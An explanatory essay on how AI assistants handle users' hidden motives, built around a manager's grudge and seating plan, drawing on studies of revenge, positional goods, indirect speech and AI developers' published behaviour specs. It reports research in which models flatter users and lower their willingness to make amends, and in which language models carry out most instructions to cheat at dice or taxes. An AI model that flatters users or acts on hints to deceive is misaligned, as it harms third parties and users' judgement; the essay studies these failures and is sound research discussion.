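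A larger problem is that people can fully endorse a grudge. Suppose Mara has heard the colleague's side, thought it over for a month and read everything the assistant had to say about forgiveness. However the options are worded, she still wants him to miss the dinner, and she is proud of not being a pushover. She endorses the grudge as wholeheartedly as Frankfurt's willing addict endorses his craving, and because she is stubborn, she would easily pass the stability test.

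Mara's wish for the seat might do worse on the test. Many people look down on status-seeking, so when the assistant asks her to reflect, she may say that she doesn't want to care where she sits. She might believe this and still be delighted to be seated beside the chief executive. When people are ashamed of a motive, the test can therefore reject a harmless wish and approve a spiteful one.

The test works better for finding out what someone wants than for deciding whether anyone should help them get it. For this reason, Harsanyi excluded malice as a separate step, after correcting for the effects of ignorance and haste on people's preferences. But reflection can also reveal a better motive than malice within a grudge. Mara may discover that she doesn't much care whether the colleague has a pleasant evening, as long as the chief executive learns who did the work. An assistant can in good conscience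 help her make that known.

### Status as a positional good

Helping someone gain status may also hurt other people, though less visibly than helping with a grudge. Economists call status a positional good because its value depends on how much of it a person has compared with others. A seat beside the chief executive confers status because only two people can have one, so helping a user get one keeps it from someone else.

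Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their real income to be ahead. Participants cared most about being ahead in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about being ahead in holiday time. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, found mostly similar results in France. Both surveys were hypothetical, and people give up imaginary income more easily than real income. The ranking of goods is still useful, because an assistant that helps a user get an extra week's holiday takes little from the user's colleagues, while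 one that helps a user win more of the boss's attention may well be taking it from someone else.

Suppose Mara and another manager, Tomas, both want the one free seat beside the chief executive, which is worth 4 units to either of them. Each has an assistant that can compete for it by arranging favours and writing to the organisers, which takes 1 unit off its user's result. If only one competes, that assistant's user gets the seat. If both or neither compete, each manager has an even chance. The table gives the average result for Mara and then for Tomas.

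| | Tomas's assistant holds back | Tomas's assistant competes |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's assistant holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Mara's assistant competes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mara is better off if her assistant competes, whatever Tomas's assistant does, and the same is true for Tomas. So both assistants compete, their efforts cancel out, and Mara and Tomas each end up with 1 instead of 2. Harvard Magazine compares the contests that worry Solnick and Hemenway to an accelerating treadmill, on which everyone runs without getting ahead. Their example is cosmetic surgery, which raises the standard for everybody else.

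Assistants can increase the total waste by reducing the effort needed to compete, because this attracts more competitors. If everyone who competes has an equal chance, each of n competitors can expect to gain 4/n minus the effort they spend. When competing takes 1 unit of effort, it is worthwhile for at most three people, who together spend 3 units. When it takes 0.1, it is worthwhile for up to 39 people, who together spend 3.9. The organisers then also have emails from 39 people to read instead of three.

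The economist Robert Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that races for position often impose large economic costs, not just hurt feelings, on others who cannot easily avoid them. He proposes a charge that applies to everyone, modelled on pollution charges. An assistant that held back on its own would only move Mara from 1 to 0 and give the seat to Tomas. The organisers can do better by drawing lots or assigning seats by role, because that stops both sides from competing.

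But some competition for status gives other people something they want. Suppose the organisers offer the seat to whoever prepares the better speech for the first award, and both managers' speeches get used during the evening. If each speech is worth 2 units to the guests, the managers still end up with 1 each but the guests gain 4, for a total of 6. If neither manager had competed, the total would have been 4. The students whose volunteering for charity doubled when their classmates could see it are a real example, because the charity gained helpers whatever the students' motives.

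This may be the usual case, because people normally have to offer something in return for freely given respect, such as skill or generosity. But people can also gain respect by taking credit for someone else's work, as Mara's colleague did. So an assistant has good reason to help users gain status, and more reason to suggest the speech than the emails.

### Whether revenge satisfies

A friend might help Mara get even because they assume it would make her feel better. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert tested this assumption in three studies, reported in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*. In the first, 48 students played an investment game for small sums of money with three players they believed were fellow students. One of these players, controlled by a computer, urged everyone to cooperate and then stopped contributing. That player finished with $5.59 on average, and the participants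 with $2.51.

Some participants could then fine the other players, paying five cents for every fifteen cents taken away. Fourteen of the 15 in this group fined the cheat. Another group never heard about fines, and a third predicted how they would feel if they could impose them. A later study with 75 students added a group who saw another player impose the fine. The table gives each group's average mood on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

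| | First study | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Could punish the cheat | 3.52 | 3.74 |
| Had no chance to punish | 4.79 | 4.58 |
| Predicted their mood after punishing | 4.53 | 4.43 |
| Saw someone else punish | – | 4.33 |

People who could punish felt worse than those who couldn't, and worse than others had predicted. They also thought about the cheat more. Ten minutes after the first game, they rated how much she was on their minds at 4.33 out of 7, compared with 2.67 for those who couldn't punish. Yet everyone in the punishment group believed they would have felt even worse if they hadn't punished her. In a separate study, 98 students who only imagined the game expected punishment to lift their mood from 2.36 to 4.33 and to make them think about the cheat less.

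Carlsmith and colleagues conclude that people who punish someone keep thinking about the offence, while people who can't punish tend to decide that it didn't matter much and move on. But the comparison groups had only about 15 people each. Only the people who could punish had to decide whether to, and making that decision may itself have worsened their mood. Losing three dollars to a stranger is also a much smaller injury than losing credit for months of work to a colleague down the corridor.

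Other experiments have found that revenge can feel good. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* describes one study in which people who took revenge had fewer aggressive thoughts afterwards under certain conditions, and another in which people who didn't retaliate felt angrier. A study in The Psychologist found more positive feelings after retaliation, but only among participants who tended to seek revenge. *Evaluation of Hedonic Pleasure From Taking Revenge* describes revenge as often bringing both satisfaction and discontent, which may partly explain why the findings differ.

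Further experiments described in The Psychologist suggest that the satisfaction of revenge may depend partly on whether the offender understands what they did wrong. If so, leaving the colleague off a guest list is poor revenge, because Mara wants to be able to say that she ran out of chairs. If he believes her, he won't know that she left him out for stealing credit.

In *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015), the psychologist Michael McCullough argues that the function of revenge is deterrence, and he hopes that institutions can find other ways to provide it. That would give Mara's grudge the substitute it seemed to lack. The assistant could help her keep a record of who wrote what, or get her name on the next report before it circulates. Carlsmith and colleagues cite evidence that people in a juror's position, who punish on behalf of others, care more about giving offenders what they deserve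 than about deterring them. Someone who was personally wronged may have other aims. But even if Mara wants justice more than protection, a corrected record would give her some justice.

The experiments weaken the excuse that helping her would at least make her happy, but they don't show that she would regret the snub. The average participant's bad mood isn't a good enough reason to override an adult who knows what she wants. The main reason not to help her with the snub is its effect on the colleague.

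### Flattery and making up

An assistant can also encourage Mara's grudge just by agreeing with her, and models tend to respond as if people who describe a conflict want validation.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), who found that models endorse users' actions more often than humans do, also tested how this agreement affects people. Their *Science* paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either the writer or the Reddit readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat with a model that the team had set up either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it.

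Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after flattering replies.

| | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
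| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed conflicts in their own lives, as one would expect, since they already had opinions about them, but a single conversation still made a difference. In their letters to the other person in the dispute, half of the participants in the flattering condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

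In one experiment, half the participants were told that a person had written the reply. They trusted it more and rated it more highly than those who thought it came from an AI, but flattery did not influence them more. Across the experiments, participants rated flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to consult the same source again. Many called the flattering model "objective" or "fair".

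The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may have come from disapproving replies making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition is hard to construct because participants often took "neutral" replies as agreement. They also measured intentions and letters, and did not follow up to see who made peace.

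Being more willing to repair a relationship isn't always better, either. In the imagined disputes, readers had blamed the writer, but Mara may really be the injured party. An assistant that talked her into apologising to a colleague who stole her work would not be helping her. Her grudge deserves sympathy if he did steal it, but much less if her boss put the colleague's name on the work by mistake.

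The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be how flattery discourages people from making up with the other person, although the analysis was exploratory. If the assistant told Mara only that her anger made sense, it would not prompt her to find out whose mistake it was.

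## Being helped without having to ask openly

Mara might not want the assistant to discuss her motives, however gently. She could hint to a human secretary that she would like the seat, and neither would have to mention why. An AI assistant could be tactful in the same way, but it might then be just as willing to leave out the colleague.

### Why people hint

Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) start *The logic of indirect speech* with a driver stopped by a police officer for running a red light. The driver would rather pay a bribe than a ticket, but he doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. He can say nothing, offer $50 openly, or hint, for example by saying it might be best to take care of it here. Suppose the ticket costs $200 and an arrest for bribery costs him $2,000 (both figures are invented).

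| | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average if half are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Offer a bribe openly | $50 | $2,000 | $1,025 |
| Hint at a bribe | $50 | $200 | $125 |

If q is the share of officers who are honest, a hint costs the driver on average

q × ticket + (1 − q) × bribe

which is less than the ticket unless every officer is honest. With these figures, an open offer is better than silence only if fewer than about 8% of officers are honest.

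A driver's hint at a bribe works because a corrupt officer will act on a vaguer remark than an honest officer will. In the simplest version of the model, where both kinds of officer react to vagueness the same way, hinting is never the best choice. Pinker and colleagues think the reactions differ because an honest officer would have to prove the bribe in court, and innocent drivers sometimes say the same words. The driver has plausible deniability, meaning he can credibly deny the intention because he never stated it.

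Most requests don't carry a risk of arrest, but people hint anyway. Pinker and colleagues mention a restaurant critic whose magazine sent him to bribe his way to a table without a reservation. He risked only a refusal, but was so anxious about it that he said things like "I hope you can fit us in". They explain that a maître d' expects to be in charge of the tables, and an open bribe treats him as someone to trade with, which is awkward if he doesn't want to trade. A dinner guest who offers to pay his host makes a similar mistake. If Mara asked the organisers outright for the seat and they refused, she would have to keep working with people who knew she had asked.

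### Knowing that the other person knows

People also hint when the hint fools nobody. In another of Pinker and colleagues' examples, Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines. Both know what he meant, but Sally can still think that Harry may take her for naive, and Harry can think that Sally may take him for too dense to notice the refusal. If he had asked her to come up and have sex, the proposition would have become common knowledge, meaning that each would know about it, know that the other knew, know that the other knew they knew, and so on. Pinker and colleagues argue that the two can carry on as friends after the hint but not after the open request, because then they would have to ignore something that each could see the other knew. A hint can therefore help as long as denying its meaning is possible, even if the denial isn't very plausible.

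Suppose the assistant puts Mara beside the chief executive and presents the plan without comment. She may suspect that it has guessed why she would like the seat, but she doesn't have to respond. If the assistant adds that she will enjoy people seeing her there, she has to agree, deny it or ignore it. Pinker and colleagues suggest that people avoid plain statements partly because eavesdroppers can understand them and gossips can repeat them accurately. Both are easier when the remark stays in the chat history.

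This may be why someone would hint to software at all. An assistant can't arrest Mara or avoid her in the corridor. In the bribery example, a driver who knew that every officer was corrupt would pay the same $50 whether he hinted or offered openly. If Mara hints, it would have to be because somebody else might read the conversation, or because she would rather not see herself type the request.

Common knowledge doesn't always force people to speak up. Berstler, in *The Structure of Open Secrets*, describes a family in which everyone knows that a grandmother's will unfairly favours her son Chet, and knows that the others know. When Chet says he is glad the will is so fair, his relative Amelia agrees with him. The family keeps up the pretence for years because Chet would make a scene and withdraw from them if confronted. Berstler argues that a social norm against acknowledging the fact sustains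 such a secret, and that people don't acknowledge the norm either. So even if Mara and her secretary were both certain of what the other knew, it could still be rude of him to mention it.

### The case for a tactful assistant

The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended this kind of reticence in "Concealment and Exposure", a 1998 essay prompted by the publicity about Bill Clinton and Monica Lewinsky. As D'Arcy explains in *Concealment And Exposure*, a review of the book that reprints the essay, Nagel argues that people's inner lives are too chaotic to put on display, so to get along they have to hold a lot back and tactfully ignore much of what others let slip. Nagel doesn't think this is dishonest, because everyone understands the convention. Without it, people would constantly face quarrels and hurt feelings over thoughts that could have stayed private, and everyone's inner life would be open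 to public supervision.

An assistant that reads a person's email could create a small version of that supervision. Suppose Mara grumbles about her colleague in an email to a friend, and the next morning the assistant offers to help her with her resentment. She would probably stop grumbling in writing, even if it had been doing her good and she had no plans to act on the resentment.

Tact also makes mistakes less harmful. Suppose the assistant wrongly concludes that Mara wants people to notice her. If it gives her the seat without comment, she has a good seat that she didn't particularly want, but if it explains its reasoning, it has also accused her of vanity. A good human aide would risk being wrong about the seat without mentioning his guess about her motive.

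Keeping quiet is different from lying. Mahon notes in *Secrets vs. Lies* that most people think keeping a secret is generally permissible and lying is generally wrong. If Mara asks why she is at the top table, the assistant shouldn't make up a reason about the view of the stage. It could truthfully say it thought she would like the seat, and she could leave it at that.

The comparison with an aide is imperfect, however, because Mara can guess what her secretary has worked out but may not realise that a silent AI assistant has drawn any conclusion about her. Tact in conversation therefore does not justify a company in hiding what its assistant has stored about Mara, who can decide for herself whether to look at it.

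### Getting what one would not dare to request

The main objection is that an assistant that silently understands people will also help them do things they would be ashamed to ask for. In the bribery example, the officer who takes the hint is the corrupt one. Pinker and colleagues point out that the driver is vague to stop an honest officer from doing his job. Mara would be reluctant to tell a secretary to leave the colleague out, because she would have to say it aloud and the secretary might object. She would find it much easier to tell an assistant to invite "people who get along" and let it infer that the colleague should be left out.

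The most direct evidence for this worry is in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). In its first study, 597 Americans each had ten die rolls to report and earned the reported number of cents for each roll. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60 cents.

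One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 1, report 6". Some chose which of three sets of example reports to train the program on: accurate ones, ones that were sometimes too high, or ones that were always 6. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, with 801 people, those offered the program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, and those who did were about as honest as the people who had to delegate in the first study.

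| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a program | about 75% |
| Chose the program's training data | about 50% |
| Set only a goal for the program | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they didn't have to spell out how. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell himself he left the details to the program, but a person who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has written down a lie.

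The honesty rate for the dial is close to the 14% that random choice would produce, since only one of its seven positions counted as honest. But participants don't seem to have chosen at random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a public summary of the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, compared with the one in six expected by chance. The main findings also held when the team compared the reported die rolls instead of counting honest participants.

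Deniability may not explain the whole pattern. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% even among people who had to write out the rules, which the team had not expected. The researchers also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, and found no clear pattern in the answers. The vaguer methods may have eased people's consciences, but the study didn't observe that directly.

### Asking a language model to cheat

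People usually give AI assistants written requests, so the team had 390 participants write instructions for the die-roll task, one set for a person and one for a language model. The writers reported that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, which is similar to the rate for explicit rules and far below the rate for the dial. They did not ask for cheating significantly more often when writing for the model than when writing for a person.

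The team then repeated the experiment with a tax game, in which 695 participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35% of it to the Red Cross. On average, participants intended the language model to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human agent. One participant wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Others were less direct. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes someone in the die-roll task who told the agent to do what it thought was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

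Independent readers thought that 40% of the die-roll instructions asked for cheating, while the writers themselves put the figure at 25%. Some writers may have been unwilling to admit what they had hinted at, or the readers may have seen hints that nobody intended. An assistant would have the same difficulty telling whether Mara was hinting at something when she asked for people who get along. Hints may also have been more common in the study than in ordinary life, because participants first watched a video of sample instructions, some of which hinted at cheating.

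Almost 1,000 other people then carried out the die-roll instructions, and 869 carried out those for the tax game. Although they earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, they fully complied with only 42% of the instructions to cheat completely at dice and 26% of those to declare no income. GPT-4 complied with 93% and 61%, respectively.

In the tax game, however, people and GPT-4 refused outright equally often, each declaring the full income in 35% of these cases. People compromised more often, declaring part of the income 39% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-4. A human secretary might also compromise with Mara, for example by leaving her colleague on the list but seating him at a distant table.

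The team also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Without extra safeguards, Llama carried out 79% of the requests to cheat fully at dice, and the other three models carried out 98%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones, especially since newer models differed so much in how readily they pursued hidden sales goals.

Köbis and colleagues tried three warnings. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, which GPT-4 wrote based on AI companies' stated values. Another described inaccurate reporting of the die roll as dishonest. The strictest was "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." The team placed each warning in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's message.

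GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of these warnings. In the die-roll task, the three newer models did so only when the strictest warning came at the end of the participant's message. This safeguard is impractical because people who want to cheat won't add the warning themselves, and a company adding it for them would have to anticipate every kind of cheating. A warning for Mara's guest list would be even harder to write, because a list that leaves out the colleague contains no false statement, whereas a misreported die roll contradicts a number on the screen.

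Market pressure could make the problem worse. In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing how various people and programs had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. A company whose assistant ignored improper hints might therefore lose customers to a company whose assistant acted on those hints.

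These experiments differ from an office dinner in that participants could gain only 25 cents by cheating at dice, and the money came from a research budget. People might be more reluctant to hurt a colleague they see every day, or less reluctant if they thought he deserved it. But the experiments support the general worry that some people hold back from a dishonest act only because they would have to do it themselves or describe it to someone else.

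### Where tact becomes complicity

A tactful assistant spares Mara from having to ask, which is welcome when she wants the seat and worrying when she wants the colleague kept out. Two of Berstler's cases help explain the difference. In the family with the unfair will, the relatives who lose money are the ones who choose to keep quiet about it. In the other case, from the film *The Assistant*, a young woman named Jane tries to report that her boss, a film producer, has hired someone in order to have sex with her. The human resources officer seems not to follow her hints, then discourages her from complaining. As she leaves, he tells her not to worry because she isn't the boss's type, which shows that he understood all along. His silence harms the new employee, who has no part in the conversation.

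This suggests asking whom the silence harms and whether they have any say in it. If the assistant helps someone look good in front of an ex, or keeps quiet about why Owen looks up his classmates, nobody else is much affected. Mara's seat is a slightly harder case because Tomas wants it too. But someone has to have it, and Tomas can see who does and ask the organisers how they chose. The colleague may never learn that there was a decision to question, and nobody can speak up for him because the matter is left unsaid to spare Mara embarrassment.

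Nagel's argument doesn't cover the snub either. D'Arcy complains that Nagel's liberalism shelters a sexist employer's contempt for his female employees by treating it as private. The objection is serious if sheltering the contempt also protects what the employer does because of it. But Nagel defends reticence about thoughts and feelings, and one can accept that defence without extending it to actions that affect other people. The assistant can leave Mara's resentment alone while she is only complaining to a friend, but more than her inner life is at stake once she wants help acting on it.

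A man might ask an assistant for a "concerned" note about his teammate's errors, hoping the teammate will lose the project, and hint that the errors should sound worse than they were. He would be embarrassed if the assistant mentioned his hope. It can keep quiet about that as long as it doesn't exaggerate the errors.

Tact is less useful when a person doesn't recognise his own motive. The manager who feels threatened by his junior colleague doesn't know it, so he isn't hinting at anything or keeping a secret. If an assistant helps him find more faults in her drafts without mentioning the motive, it spares him an uncomfortable thought but leaves her worse off.

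### Who answers for a hint

Suppose the colleague finds out he wasn't invited and asks who left him out. Mara is responsible if she told the assistant to invite people who get along, expecting it to drop his name, and sent the list after seeing that it had. She wanted the result, took a step to bring it about and accepted it. Her vague wording doesn't reduce her blame, though it makes it harder to prove, as it does for the driver.

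Now suppose Mara asked only for a guest list, and the assistant left him off because it had found her resentful emails. The list had two hundred names, and she didn't notice he was missing. If she had meant to invite him despite her grudge, he was snubbed though no person decided to snub him. The company that built the assistant should answer for that. Mara would be responsible too if she had noticed the omission in time and let it stand.

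A human secretary who took the hint would share the blame, and knowing this might make him hesitate. He could also tell the colleague what had happened. Software has no reputation to protect or job to lose, so unless the company accepts some responsibility for how its product interprets hints, part of the blame may fall on nobody. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes a ride-hailing company's pricing algorithm that encouraged drivers to relocate to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. Probably nobody had told it to cheat, only to pursue profit, but the company chose that goal and received the money.

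Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. In Mara's case that evidence could mislead, because a log might show only that she never mentioned the colleague and that the assistant removed him, whether she had been hinting or had no idea. The researchers also recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. An assistant handling a guest list would then remove someone only when the user clearly said so, however obvious the hint. Mara would be in the same position as the participants who had to write explicit rules, a quarter of whom cheated anyway. She might still type his name, but it would be clear that she had left him out.

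## What an assistant can do with a suspected motive

If Mara has to type her colleague's name to remove him, she can't get him removed by hinting. But dropping a guest is a drastic response to a suspicion, and the assistant has milder ones. Suppose it has concluded from her messages and earlier lists that she would probably like to sit beside the chief executive and may resent the colleague. It could ignore this, plan around it, ask her a question, act on it without telling her, tell her about it or refuse to help.

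### Six ways to respond

The assistant can keep to the request by drawing up the list and seating people by role, as if it had never read Mara's email. It then can't misjudge her motives or embarrass her, but she may end up by the kitchen door and have to ask for a better seat, which she hoped to avoid. The assistant should also start from the staff directory, because a list based on her recent invitations would leave out the same people she did.

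The assistant can often find a seating plan that makes sense whatever Mara's motive. If clients are coming, each member of her team could host a different table of them. Mara and the colleague would then sit apart, which she would welcome if she resents him and probably wouldn't mind if she doesn't. The assistant could also offer three options for her own seat and describe what she would be doing in each. Such plans are rarely ideal for anyone, though. If she and the colleague get on well, she loses his company for the evening.

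A neutral question lets the user choose without explaining herself. She can respectably give either answer to "Should your team sit together or host separate tables?", but "Would you rather not sit near him?" has only one respectable answer and reveals what the assistant suspects. Even good questions take time, and an assistant that asked about every detail would hardly be worth using.

A tactful secretary would handle the seat silently. Mara will see her name at the top table when she reads the plan, and she can move it. Silence is much riskier when she is unlikely to notice what the assistant did, as with one name missing from two hundred, because she can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about.

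Naming the motive gives the user the chance to say it is wrong, and it may be the only way to help someone who doesn't recognise their own motive. But "you seem to resent him" is an accusation. The assistant can usually point to the behaviour instead. If a manager keeps finding fault with his junior colleague's drafts, the assistant could tell him that he has left three times as many comments on hers as on anyone else's, and let him work out why.

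Declining a request protects other people. If Mara wants a message telling the colleague that the venue is full when it has forty empty seats, the assistant can refuse because the message is false, without mentioning her grudge. Refusing on suspicion alone would insult managers whose venues really were full.

### When a guess is good enough

Suppose the assistant is thinking of moving the colleague to a far table, where he would have just as pleasant an evening. Let p be the probability that Mara resents him, B the benefit to her of the move if she does, and C the cost to her if she doesn't, such as having to redo the plan. D is the cost to her of feeling seen through when the guess is right. Compared with keeping to the request, the move is worth on average

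p × (B − D) − (1 − p) × C

This is positive when

p > C / (B − D + C)

as long as B is greater than D. If D is as large as B, even a correct guess leaves her no better off, so no probability is high enough.

With B = 5, C = 4 and D = 0, the threshold is 4/9, or 44%. The assistant's suspicion was 64% after two independent omissions, so the assistant may move the colleague. If Mara would mind the assistant recognizing her motive and D is 3, the threshold rises to 4/6, or 67%, and a suspicion of 64% is no longer enough.

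Exceeding the threshold only makes the move better than doing nothing. The table compares the move with the other choices, again using invented values. Separate tables are worth 2 to Mara whatever her motive, and answering a question subtracts 0.5 for her time and patience.

| What the assistant does | If she resents him | If she doesn't | Average at 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the request | 0 | 0 | 0 |
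| Has the team host separate tables | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Asks whether the team should sit together | 4.5 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Moves him without comment | 5 | −4 | 1.8 |
| Moves him and tells her why | 2 | −4 | −0.2 |

Moving him without comment passes the 44% test and still does worse than separate tables, which require no guess. If M is the value of an option that works under either motive, the assistant should prefer its guess only when

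p > (C + M) / (B − D + C)

With M = 2 and D = 0, that is 67%. With D = 3 it is 100%, and even a guess that was certain to be right would only do as well as the separate tables. The last row of the table is probably also too favorable, since a false accusation would hurt Mara more than a badly placed guest.

Asking her is the best option, but only if her answer reflects what she wants. If she resents the colleague and says "together" to keep up appearances, the assistant has wasted her time. On these figures, asking is better than the separate tables only if she would answer frankly more than 78% of the time. She seems likely to be that frank if the assistant asks about tables, but very unlikely to be if it asks about a grudge.

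An assistant can also make its mistakes less harmful. If Mara checks the plan before anyone else sees it, the harm to her from a wrong guess might drop from 4 to 1, which, with D = 0, lowers the threshold from 44% to 17%. Having her check the plan is a better way to meet the threshold than reading more of her email to become surer of her motive.

### What the calculation omits

The formula leaves out the colleague. He loses nothing by sitting at a far table, but suppose the assistant left him off the list and this hurt him by 4. If the assistant is 64% sure of the grudge, subtracting 4 from 1.8 gives −2.2, which is clearly against leaving him off. If it is 100% sure, Mara gains 5 and he loses 4, so the sum favours leaving him off. Harsanyi's rule prevents this by excluding whatever part of the 5 comes from spite.

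The formula also gives companies a reason to hide what their assistants infer. A company can bring D close to zero by keeping users from ever learning of the inferences, and more of the assistant's guesses will then pass, though Mara would be no better served. A fairer version would set D by how she would feel if she found out, however unlikely that is. The silent move would then have to meet the 67% threshold, and it would fail.

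The assistant's estimate of p may also be unreliable. In one test, the General User Model's confidence scores did worse than a program that answered 50% every time. Suppose an assistant assigns a 64% chance of a grudge to each user in a group, but only 40% of them have one. Silently moving the colleague then makes the users in that group worse off by an average of 0.4.

Nor does a high p settle whether the assistant should have been looking for grudges at all.

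### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long description of how they want their models to behave, and each uses its document in training or as a target for it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* dates from January 2026. OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions.

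Anthropic asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. OpenAI warns, in a new passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made.

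That nearly settles one of Mara's cases. Her assistant may point out that people will notice if the colleague isn't there, but it may not slip him back onto the list on the prediction that she will forgive him by spring.

The new Spec also has a subsection called "consider context carefully". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it covers how memories and past conversations should inform a model's view of what people intend. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use such context without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information, and should work it in silently or naturally where it can. In an example from Loupia's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026), a user who has confided a pregnancy in one conversation later asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants,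 and ChatGPT has to leave the pregnancy out.

Few people would get that example wrong. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. Mara's seat is a difficult case because putting her beside the chief executive without comment could count as either using context naturally or privately deciding what she really wants. The best test is probably whether she can see the choice and easily reverse it.

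Anthropic lists assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the faults of an overcautious model, along with moralising when nobody asked. Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would work best across that whole group. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm. Claude can grant others, such as a request for help with a seating plan, even if most senders have bad motives, because little is at stake.

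An assistant should respond differently when a user's ill intent is clear. In Anthropic's example, a user asks how to reset the password to an online bank account. Claude should explain how, unless the user says that the account is their grandmother's and they want to steal her money. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) similarly tells the model to be more cautious when a user clearly shows an intent to do harm, and perhaps to refuse help it would otherwise give. OpenAI concedes that people can rephrase the request to hide their purpose, but doesn't want the model to contribute to harm knowingly.

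Both companies describe people who reveal their purpose in the conversation, but an assistant that reads email can also know things the user never put in the request. If Mara asks for a guest list and the assistant has found a message in which she tells a friend she'll make sure he isn't there, it has much better evidence of her motive than a pattern of omissions. But she wrote it to a friend, perhaps while venting, and may still intend to invite him.

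Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree about autonomy. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and to lean towards their autonomy when a legal activity endangers only themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for having models follow a chain of command, even when some people would dislike the result. Both policies leave Mara free to be vain about her seat. The guest list is less clearly within her purview, because it belongs to the company.

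Anthropic forbids Claude from manipulating people with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only if they are accurate and relevant. Appealing to envy to sell Mara a premium table isn't relevant if the guests can't tell the tables apart. Anthropic also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. It lets businesses that deploy Claude restrict what it does for users, but not turn it against users' basic interests.

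OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a summary of an earlier version, says that models should avoid steering users with an agenda. This clearly rules out steering users for a hidden sales commission. It is less clear whether it rules out steering Mara away from her grudge for her own good, and that may be one reason the newer warning about private decisions was needed.

These documents describe aims, and the introduction to the web edition of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to them. OpenAI has also said that its models do not yet fully reflect the October text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report citing Reuters.

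*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, had already given similar advice. It defines an assistant as a system that acts in line with its user's expectations, and recommends checking with the user before doing something they may not expect. By that standard, the assistant need only mention the seat in the draft plan, but it would need Mara's permission to write to her boss about the guest list.

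### Whether assistants ask

Checking in helps only if models do it. In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on six kinds of behaviour that they thought would support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action. They used 500 simulated requests for each kind. One kind was asking clarifying questions. Each request in that test lacked a crucial piece of information, and a model lost points for guessing or for asking something too general.

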